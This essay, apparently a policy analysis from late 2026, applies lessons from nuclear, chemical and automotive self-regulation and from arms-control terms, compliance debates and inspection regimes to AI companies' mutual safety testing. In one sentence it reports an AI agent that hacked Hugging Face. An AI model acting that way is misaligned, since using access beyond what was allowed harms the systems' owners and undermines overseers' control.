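In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, spend about two weeks inside a plant watching how people work, and then grade it. The reports are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from the operators' belief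 that a second bad accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

Embarrassment among colleagues did not always make companies improve. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top leaders left. The industry's insurer added another incentive by taking the institute's grades into account when it set premiums.

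The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to promise to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. For years the association did not send outside inspectors or expel members who failed to meet the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. It covered about 1,500 firms with more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. The study weighted emissions by how poisonous each chemical was and compared each plant with what would be expected for its size and line of business. Members of the program improved more slowly than non-members.

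Firms chose whether to join, so the study can't prove that membership made them worse. It is still strong evidence against the programme's claims on pollution, because it accounts for size and industry. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. A plausible reason is that an explosion harms the plant where it happens, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

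American carmakers cooperated on pollution controls from the 1950s and shared their patents without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued their trade association and the four big manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they had all accepted. According to the government, the carmakers had also told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers in 1964, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting guilt, and promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls.

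The carmakers' joint programme had shared research and free patents, as good cooperation might, but it went wrong because the companies controlled both the pace of the work and what the regulator knew about it. Their control lasted until outsiders built a rival product.

### Where the AI companies stand

The three cases differ in four ways that matter for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms | Carmakers | AI companies in late 2026 |
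|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete for the same customers | hardly | yes | yes | yes |
| One firm's failure hurts the others | badly | somewhat | little | somewhat |
| Somebody outside the firm inspects it | regularly | not at first | no | just starting |
| Somebody can punish a bad result | regulator and insurer | nobody in the programme | regulators, who relied on the firms' information | government, in part |

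The first row is the hardest to change. In 1979 most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so no company lost customers when its engineers taught another plant a better procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and what one learns from testing the other has private value, which drives learning races.

The companies do share some risk. In September, anxiety rose about the whole AI industry, not only about the company whose agent had hacked Hugging Face. But customers can switch to a competitor when a lab has an accident, whereas they could not switch from their local power station. A serious accident that led to a ban on all the companies would remove that option, and the operators' institute was founded after an accident of that kind.

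Outside pressure has grown quickly. Six companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also say that a proposed system of government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

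Some US states have gone further by passing laws. Tam explains in *United States* that since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

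This is more backing than Responsible Care had, but much less than the nuclear operators had. An administration that approves models informally can stop without any formal process. No law yet requires routine federal inspections of AI companies, and no insurer is known to base its premiums on test results. If SAFA opened now, it could therefore embarrass a member but would struggle to make that member change.

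### Rivals or resident evaluators

The main alternative to cross-testing is to place independent evaluators inside a company, with nearly the same access as its own staff. Amodei proposed this in September, and Altman has supported it. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first such evaluator.

A resident evaluator can examine unreleased models, how staff use them internally, and the systems that should catch a misbehaving agent, none of which a rival can examine through an API. Those were the areas that needed checking in July. The arrangement also avoids most of the antitrust risk, because competitors don't have to agree on anything.

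The arrangement's weakness is its limited independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters report in The Indian Express, shows how this affects publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised something similar. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks.

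The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it only removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major cuts. Even cuts made in good faith can hide how risky a model is, because the details that show this are sometimes the ones a company wants to protect.

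The 2025 cross-test compares well with this. Each company published a long and often unflattering report on the other, and neither depended on the other for its income. The testers also had years of experience in breaking models. But they had access only to products already on the market, and each company had a reason for restraint, since one that embarrassed its rival could expect the same in return.

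A company that can afford either a resident evaluator or cross-tests by a rival, but not both, is better off with the resident evaluator if the contract guarantees publication. Finding dangerous behaviour is most useful before release, and a rival will rarely get access that early. Cross-tests are a cheap supplement that can catch faults in both the model and the resident evaluator's methods.

The nuclear operators combined the two by sending people from rival plants into each site on a team that answered to a common institute. SAFA could do the same if it decides to run its own tests. But the AI companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time, which would also stop anyone from directly comparing the laboratories.

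## Setting the term: deadlines, renewal and exit

Planning is difficult when a rival can withdraw access at any time, so written arrangements usually state how long they last and how a party may leave. Negotiators have four main ways to set these terms.

A *fixed term* ends on a set date whatever has happened, as the thirteen years of missile-plant inspections did. A *renewable term* ends on a set date unless the parties agree to continue. An *open term with notice* has no end date, but a party can leave after warning the others. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences worked this way, with six months' notice, and the United States left it in 2002. An arrangement can also last *until a fuller agreement* replaces it. Negotiators usually add an end date to this kind of arrangement as well, because a party that likes the interim terms would otherwise have no reason to finish the fuller agreement.

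### Why states choose short terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that a short term often makes a commitment believable. Her paper *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that find out how an agreement divides its gains only once it is in force. The more uncertain they are about that division, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. They gain less when outcomes contain a lot of *noise*, meaning changes that the agreement did not cause, because they learn little about how the agreement is working.

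Suppose an agreement produces benefits of 10 a year for two states, and each could get 4 a year without it. They expect to get 5 each, but after signing they discover that one gets 7 and the other 3. If the agreement is permanent, the state getting 3 would do better to leave. If the parties will reset the shares to 5 each after two years, that state loses 2 in total by staying and recovers it within two years of the reset, so a patient state would stay.

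The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted shares that could change. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited term with renegotiation let them settle. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

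Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) reports that states chose a finite term more often when they were more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when a finite term was more burdensome. The full dataset has 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dated 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its terms, so that neither judgement would influence the other. Most of the agreements have a finite term. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones.

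This is good evidence about how states write agreements, but weaker evidence that a short term makes them work better. The sample includes only agreements that governments registered with the United Nations, so it would miss informal political deals, including most of the Iranian arrangements described below and everything the United States and China have agreed on AI.

Short terms also seem to speed up negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports, also from a random sample, that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when an agreement will bind them for longer. Some of the gap may come from the subject matter of the agreements, since states may both negotiate longer over a hard problem and want a lasting agreement on it.

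### The Interim Agreement of 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. It was to last five years "unless replaced earlier" by a fuller agreement. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The freeze held the two countries at unequal levels. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those it was still building. Each could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by dismantling older ones. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

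A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled disputes in private and could discuss a complaint but not punish anyone. In 1973 the Americans asked about new silos that looked like extra missile launchers. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control posts, an explanation the Americans eventually accepted. The Soviets complained that shelters American crews had put over silos during building work blocked the view from satellites.

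The freeze did not cover bombers, mobile missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads about five years before the Soviet Union could. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the lack of limits on multiple warheads to this lead. The Americans did not want to give it up, and it helped them accept fewer launchers.

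Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987), in *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, give yearly estimates that show what followed.

| | 1972 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American launchers and bombers | 2,167 | 2,092 | −3% |
| American warheads | 7,601 | 10,580 | +39% |
| Soviet launchers and bombers | 2,207 | 2,562 | +16% |
| Soviet warheads | 2,747 | 4,352 | +58% |

The Pentagon's public figures were lower but also rose, by 47 percent for the United States and 32 percent for the Soviet Union. American submarines had 656 launch tubes throughout, but the number of warheads in them doubled. The Soviet Union caught up later, and in 1982 it had fewer land-based launchers than in 1972 but nearly four times as many warheads on them. Both countries kept to the ceilings while the number of weapons they could fire grew by thousands.

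American negotiators had tried to close two other gaps with unilateral statements. They declared that the United States would consider mobile missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims. They also announced their own definition of a "heavy" missile when the Soviets would not agree on one. *Interim Agreement* (2021), a reprint of the documents with a commentary, includes both statements. Neither bound Moscow, which later deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light ones it replaced.

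The Americans also warned that if there was no fuller agreement within five years, they might have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences. The five years ended on 3 October 1977 with the fuller agreement, SALT II, unfinished, but the United States stayed in the missile defence treaty for another 25 years. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, Washington announced on 23 September that, if Moscow did the same, it would keep observing the limits after they expired while talks continued. Moscow made a similar announcement two days later.

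The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 1972 limits for longer after the agreement expired than while it was in force. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. In 1982 Ronald Reagan said he would not undercut either agreement as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint, and in 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled, which he said was to give the Soviets more time to join in mutual restraint. He ended the policy on 27 May 1986, accusing the Soviets of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, encrypting data from missile tests and building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk (Reagan Library, 1986). In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan confirmed that the decision also covered the 1972 limits.

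The United States exceeded a SALT II limit that November, when its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a Texas base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. Reagan's complaint about the radar had some basis, since the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it was a violation, though of the missile-defence treaty and not of the offensive limits. The Soviets maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile. Reagan also objected that SALT II counted launchers instead of warheads, and said Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing.

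Both sides kept observing the terms without a treaty in force because doing so required little of them and avoided a public break. But the arrangement had no end date, notice period or agreed procedure for deciding whether the other side was showing "equal restraint", so Reagan could decide this alone.

### Iran, six months at a time

The 2013 interim deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to dilute or convert its roughly 200 kilograms enriched to nearly 20 percent. It also agreed to install no more enrichment centrifuges and not to start up a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. In return it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments, some paid only after the IAEA confirmed that the dilution was on schedule.

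The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran had a six-month term, renewable if everyone agreed. The negotiators aimed to finish a full agreement within a year but needed longer. They extended the deal by four months in July 2014, by seven in November, and then by a few days at a time in the final weeks. The two long extensions came with further payments to Iran and further Iranian steps, so each side was still getting something new. The parties concluded the full agreement on 14 July 2015 and kept the interim limits until 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the agreed cuts.

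The 2015 agreement set different durations for different commitments. Iran accepted a limit of 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge workshops for twenty years and uranium mills for twenty-five. Because monitoring was set to last longer than the limits, inspectors would have continued to see what Iran was building after it became free to build more.

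Donald Trump objected to the expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal, among other things, and took the United States out on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. The agreement had no withdrawal clause, so he did not have to give notice. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons.

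In February 2021, as an Iranian law was about to restrict inspections, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The agency's cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. Otherwise it would erase them. The two sides extended the understanding by a month and then let it lapse, though Iran later allowed inspectors to service some cameras. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras after the agency's board criticised it.

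The inspectors never received the recordings. They could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made, and no later inspection could fully recover that information. The understanding allowed time for talks in 2021. But its value depended on a condition that neither the IAEA nor Iran controlled, and Iran, the inspected party, held the evidence.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an accord in Cairo on how inspections and reporting would resume at all declared sites, including the damaged ones.

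The Cairo accord was reached as another deadline approached. Under the 2015 agreement, any member could restore UN sanctions, but this power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day process in late August. Sanctions returned in late September, although Araghchi had warned that Iran would then consider the accord void. On 20 November the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to tell Iran to report "without delay" on its uranium and bombed sites, Radio Farda reported. Iran told Grossi the same day that the accord was over, 72 days after it began.

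War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In June the IAEA told member states that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, as quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have seen none of the other sites.

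Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that Grossi's report of 13 November asks for "incremental steps" towards the return of inspections. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the report in Persian, correctly points out that the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. That inability also means that the IAEA could not clear Iran even if Iran had diverted nothing.

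### Breakout time and the gap between inspections

Breakout time for uranium is usually the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA's yardstick is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, or about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*. The work needed is

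work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a state has the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 agreement allowed, each doing 0.9 units of work a year, a typical figure for Iran's oldest type. Together they do about 4,550 units a year.

| Starting material | Enrichment of waste | Uranium needed | Work | Breakout time |
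|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 0.7% | 840 kg | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 5 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so a stockpile at 60 percent needs little more. The limit on Iran's stockpile mattered for the same reason. The 300 kilograms of gas that Iran could keep contained only about 200 kilograms of uranium, a quarter of what the four-month route requires. American officials said the 2015 agreement raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, which fits these figures. The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the months or more needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

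Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and the state starts cheating as soon as they leave. If its breakout time is 14 months, the inspectors discover the cheating with about 13 months to spare. If it is four months, they have about three months to spare. If it is five days, the state finishes 25 days before they return.

Surprise visits help, but they are not enough to guard against a fast breakout. If they come at random and average one every 30 days, the chance that at least one falls within a breakout of B days is 1 − e^(−B/30), which is 98 percent for the four-month route and 15 percent for the five-day one. Daily visits would catch the five-day breakout within about a day, but governments would then have about four days to agree on a response.

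Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile for 17 months. Araghchi said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching because of the damage. But a hidden plant with a tenth of the capacity in the table would need about 50 days to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and the gap in inspections is now ten times as long as that.

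### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It ran for ten years, and the parties could extend it once by up to five. They did so in 2021, which left no further extension available, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Much of the treaty had stopped working before it expired in 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data. The expiry therefore ended the legal limits, the right to demand that inspections resume, and each side's promise, like the one in 1972, not to interfere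 with the other's satellite monitoring.

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. In early February, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed informally observing them for at least six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that "it's hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments had informally extended arms limits in 1977 with a pair of announcements.

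Putin's offer would have revived the limits without the inspections. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, so neither side could easily have checked the 1,550 limit. The offer would still have discouraged open expansion and given negotiators a year to work. American officials objected mainly that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal. China refuses to take part in a wider deal, and Russia wants any such deal to cover Britain and France.

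The day the treaty expired, American and Russian officers agreed to restore high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021 (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Talks on new limits did not follow. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By 20 October Peskov was calling the situation "extremely dangerous" and asking for urgent talks, according to the Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026).

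In November, Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, allowed for the possibility of a new treaty that would include all the nuclear powers, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reports this and mentions no new limits. Ten months after the previous treaty expired, nothing has replaced it.

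### Terms for a subject that changes quickly

A term should end before the thing being measured can change fundamentally. The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement limited missile launchers for five years, which was too long because the United States had already tested missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, which would make launcher counts a poor measure. New START's fifteen years, including its extension, were too long for a treaty between the United States and Russia when China was about to triple its arsenal.

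AI changes faster than either. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. Given progress since then, seven months is a cautious figure. Even at that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.8 over a six-month term, 11 over a two-year term and 380 over a five-year term. Task length is not a measure of danger, but a test that a government chose at the start of a five-year agreement would almost certainly be useless by the end.

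The parties could make the duty to test last for years and list the specific tests in an annex that expires sooner, so that they do not have to renegotiate everything every six months. New START worked partly in this way, since a joint commission could adjust its inspection procedures without a new treaty. AI tests should also be tied more to events, such as model releases, than to fixed dates, because a developer can release a model the day after an annual inspection.

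The parties can agree on signals that will start a review before the term runs out. In 1972 the signal might have been the first Soviet test of a missile with several warheads, which American intelligence could detect. For AI it might be a training run above an agreed size, a score above an agreed level on a test of hacking ability, or an incident of a defined kind. Both sides must be able to see the signal, and both must have accepted it, unlike the American statements about heavy missiles, which the Soviet side had not accepted.

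The consequence a signal triggers matters as much as the signal itself. The three European governments' power to restore sanctions on Iran had an expiry date, which pushed them to act just as inspectors were regaining some access. Iran had gone far beyond the agreed limits, so they had reason to act. But a signal that only obliges the parties to meet, and leaves penalties for later, is less likely to destroy a second arrangement that is just beginning to work.

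The parties should also decide at the start who will hold the data when the arrangement ends. The recordings from 2021 could have gone to a third country, or stayed in Iran in encrypted form with a spare copy abroad and a key that neither side could use alone. AI companies could leave fingerprints of the tested models and transcripts of the tests with a referee. Someone could then determine years later whether a model had changed, even if the companies were no longer speaking. Stored data could later be analyzed with better tools, a risk Daley raised, so the parties should keep only what they would need to restart the measurements.

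Iran's letter ended the Cairo accord on the day it was sent, and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 was just as sudden. A notice period gives the other side time to respond, but only if inspections continue until it ends. The period should also be longer than the breakout time, so that a party can't give notice and then acquire what the arrangement denied it before the period ends.

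## Judging whether the cooperation is real

A party can comply fully with an arrangement for its whole term without giving anything up. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this explains much of states' good record of keeping treaties.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She finds few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

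States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they chose treaties that were easy to keep. An observer therefore has to estimate an agreement's depth, or how much it changes what the parties would have done without it, before its compliance record is informative. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: what each party was doing when it signed and where its recent trend was heading.

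Many agreements that states have kept look shallow by these measures. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not stop any American construction, because none was under way. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them.

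Deeper agreements need stronger penalties because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. If the agreed cut is 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop cheating. A cut of 37 percent needs the threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat in the model can sustain a much deeper cut. They point to the 1922 Washington treaty on warships, which they rate as the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser Atago, for example, was 20 percent heavier than announced.

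### The case for managing disputes

The critique targeted scholars who think that states mostly keep their word and that talking works better than punishment when they don't. Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out this view in *On Compliance*. They doubt that anyone can measure how often states comply in general. It is hard, for instance, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

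They assume instead that states tend to comply, and give three reasons. Officials save effort by following a rule rather than reconsidering it each time. Negotiators have already shaped the treaty to suit their governments' interests. And governments, like people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

On this view, most apparent breaches come from vague wording, from governments that lack the means to do what they promised, or from changes that take longer than the treaty allowed. Chayes and Chayes note that the United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and that the charges were open to argument, except the one about the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

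Their article came out three years before the critique, so it is not a direct reply, but it does defend shallow agreements, which they say may be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". The defence is plausible because a government can learn what a problem is, and how to work with its rivals, before it is willing to commit much to solving it.

Downs and colleagues are right that a compliance record alone cannot show whether cooperation is real. In one of Chayes and Chayes' own examples, whaling nations fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, chemical companies could point to their membership of Responsible Care while cutting pollution more slowly than non-members.

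The critics are less convincing about the treaties that scrapped intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range ones. They admit that these treaties were deep and had no enforcement provisions, but doubt that they count, because the Soviet political system was about to disappear. That objection is weak for the intermediate-range treaty, which Moscow signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

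Someone judging a partner can use both arguments by first asking how much the agreement requires and then, if the partner seems to have broken it, asking whether ambiguity, incapacity or delay could explain the breach.

### What a passed test is worth

Inspections and tests give more direct evidence of cheating, but their value depends on how easily a cheat can pass. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its partner is cheating, and that honest parties pass a test 95 percent of the time. If c is the share of cheats that pass, the chance that a partner that has passed is cheating is

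0.3c / (0.3c + 0.7 × 0.95).

| Cheats that pass | Chance of cheating after a pass | Chance of cheating after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 20% | 8% | 87% |

If 80 percent of cheats pass a test, a pass should barely change the government's suspicion, but a failure should roughly double it. An easy test can therefore be worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as reassurance.

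Repeating an easy test helps only if each attempt gives a cheat a new chance of failing. If it does, nine passes on a test that 80 percent of cheats pass are about as strong evidence of honesty as one pass on a test that 20 percent of cheats pass. But a cheat with a good hiding place can use it every time. Suppose four in five cheats have such a hiding place and always pass, while honest parties still fail one test in twenty by accident. Only 63 percent of honest parties would pass all nine tests, so a perfect record would raise the estimated probability that a party is cheating from 30 to 35 percent.

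The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment was hard to fake because the visitors brought their own instruments. AI tests are often easier to fake. If a developer knows the questions or submits a substitute model, a dangerous model may pass nearly as often as a safe one.

The first row of the table describes a test that is applied in the wrong place. Honest parties and cheats pass equally often, so the result provides no information about whether a party is honest. Three arrangements show how this and other weaknesses have let governments use inspection as cover.

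### German disarmament and the sites in Russia

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from producing military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. In January 1920 the Allies set up three commissions, for land, sea and air forces, to check that Germany disarmed. The treaty required Germany to pay for the commissions and give them any documents they needed (U.S. State Department, *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*).

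*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, describes the problems of the commissions that inspected German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it, and by then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands. German officials obstructed the inspectors, who were too few and had no power to punish anyone. The treaty also did not define "war material". A British general on one of the commissions asked, "Is a field kitchen war material?" Factories used practically the same machinery to make sporting rifles and military ones.

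The inspections still achieved a good deal. Germany had carried out the air terms by May 1922 and most of the naval and military terms by the end of that year. But the commissions' authority covered only the clauses with deadlines, about half the total. The bans on making tanks and gas and on sending military missions abroad had no deadline, and it was unclear who should enforce them. Germany broke these rules in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

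Germany and the Soviet Union were unlikely partners, since the German army had helped to crush communist uprisings that Moscow supported. But Johnson explains in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that both were hostile to Poland and to the postwar settlement. The Germans wanted somewhere to develop forbidden weapons and train officers, while the Soviets wanted German technology and expertise.

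Germany and the Soviet Union ran three main sites together. From 1925 the Germans leased an airbase at Lipetsk, and over the next three years hundreds of pilots, mechanics and observers passed through it. Six of the seven remaining German aircraft manufacturers signed contracts to develop prototypes for testing there. In return, the Soviet air force could examine all the equipment and train its own men alongside the Germans.

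Gas trials began outside Moscow in 1926, with German chemists posing as employees of an agricultural company. Because some of the test runs were inaccurate, the partners moved the work to a larger and more remote site, Tomka. At Kama, a tank school on the Volga, more than 200 German and Soviet students learned to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles. Soviet engineers also adopted a German suspension system and gun sights, and German engineers copied the three-man turret from a Soviet tank.

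This was real cooperation by the definition used so far, which shows that cooperation can be deep and well run yet very bad for everyone outside it. Both governments risked a scandal, and one broke on 3 December 1926, when the Manchester Guardian revealed arms shipments from Russia to the German army. The German government fell, but the partners paused for a time and then expanded the work, and by 1931 there were hundreds of people at the three bases. Neither side had to trust the other's long-term aims, because each could judge for itself whether the aircraft flew and the training was useful. Most of the bases closed in 1933, once Hitler felt confident enough to train and test in Germany.

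The Allies had plenty of warning. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuters summary of a control commission report accusing Germany of secretly training young men and hiding weapons. The Manchester Guardian's story followed eighteen months later, in December 1926. The next month, the Allies withdrew the commission at Britain's request. According to Johnson, Britain by then saw Germany as a potential partner, while France still saw it as a future enemy.

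Accounts differ on the official verdict. Johnson reports that the commission's final report said its mission had failed. But according to Time's *Momentous Transition*, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the senior Allied officer responsible for military supervision, announced that Germany had fully complied. "That is not true," the magazine commented, though it thought Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe. That was a defensible view of Germany's strength in 1927, but it depended on continued monitoring. The League of Nations took over the monitoring but never carried out an inspection.

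Within two years of taking power, Hitler had tripled the size of the army, and he could draw on prototypes and officers from the Soviet sites. Johnson attributes much of Germany's lead in the arms race of the 1930s to the earlier work at those sites. Their contribution is hard to measure because, as Burns and Urquidi warn, no precise figures exist for illegal training or weapons testing. Conscription and heavy spending after 1933 probably mattered more to the army's size, while the sites saved time in designing weapons and training specialists.

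Germany had not volunteered for the inspections. Tanner argues in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992) that controls imposed on a defeated state cannot turn into lasting agreements because they rest on coercion. He also concludes that disarming Germany divided the Allies. Their division mattered as much as German concealment, because the inspectors had found and reported violations.

### The biological visits

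In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described a large secret programme to develop biological weapons. A 1972 convention banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Under pressure from Washington and London, Mikhail Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see some of the sites. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) is an account by David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits. The Trilateral Agreement is unrelated to the Trilateral Initiative on plutonium.

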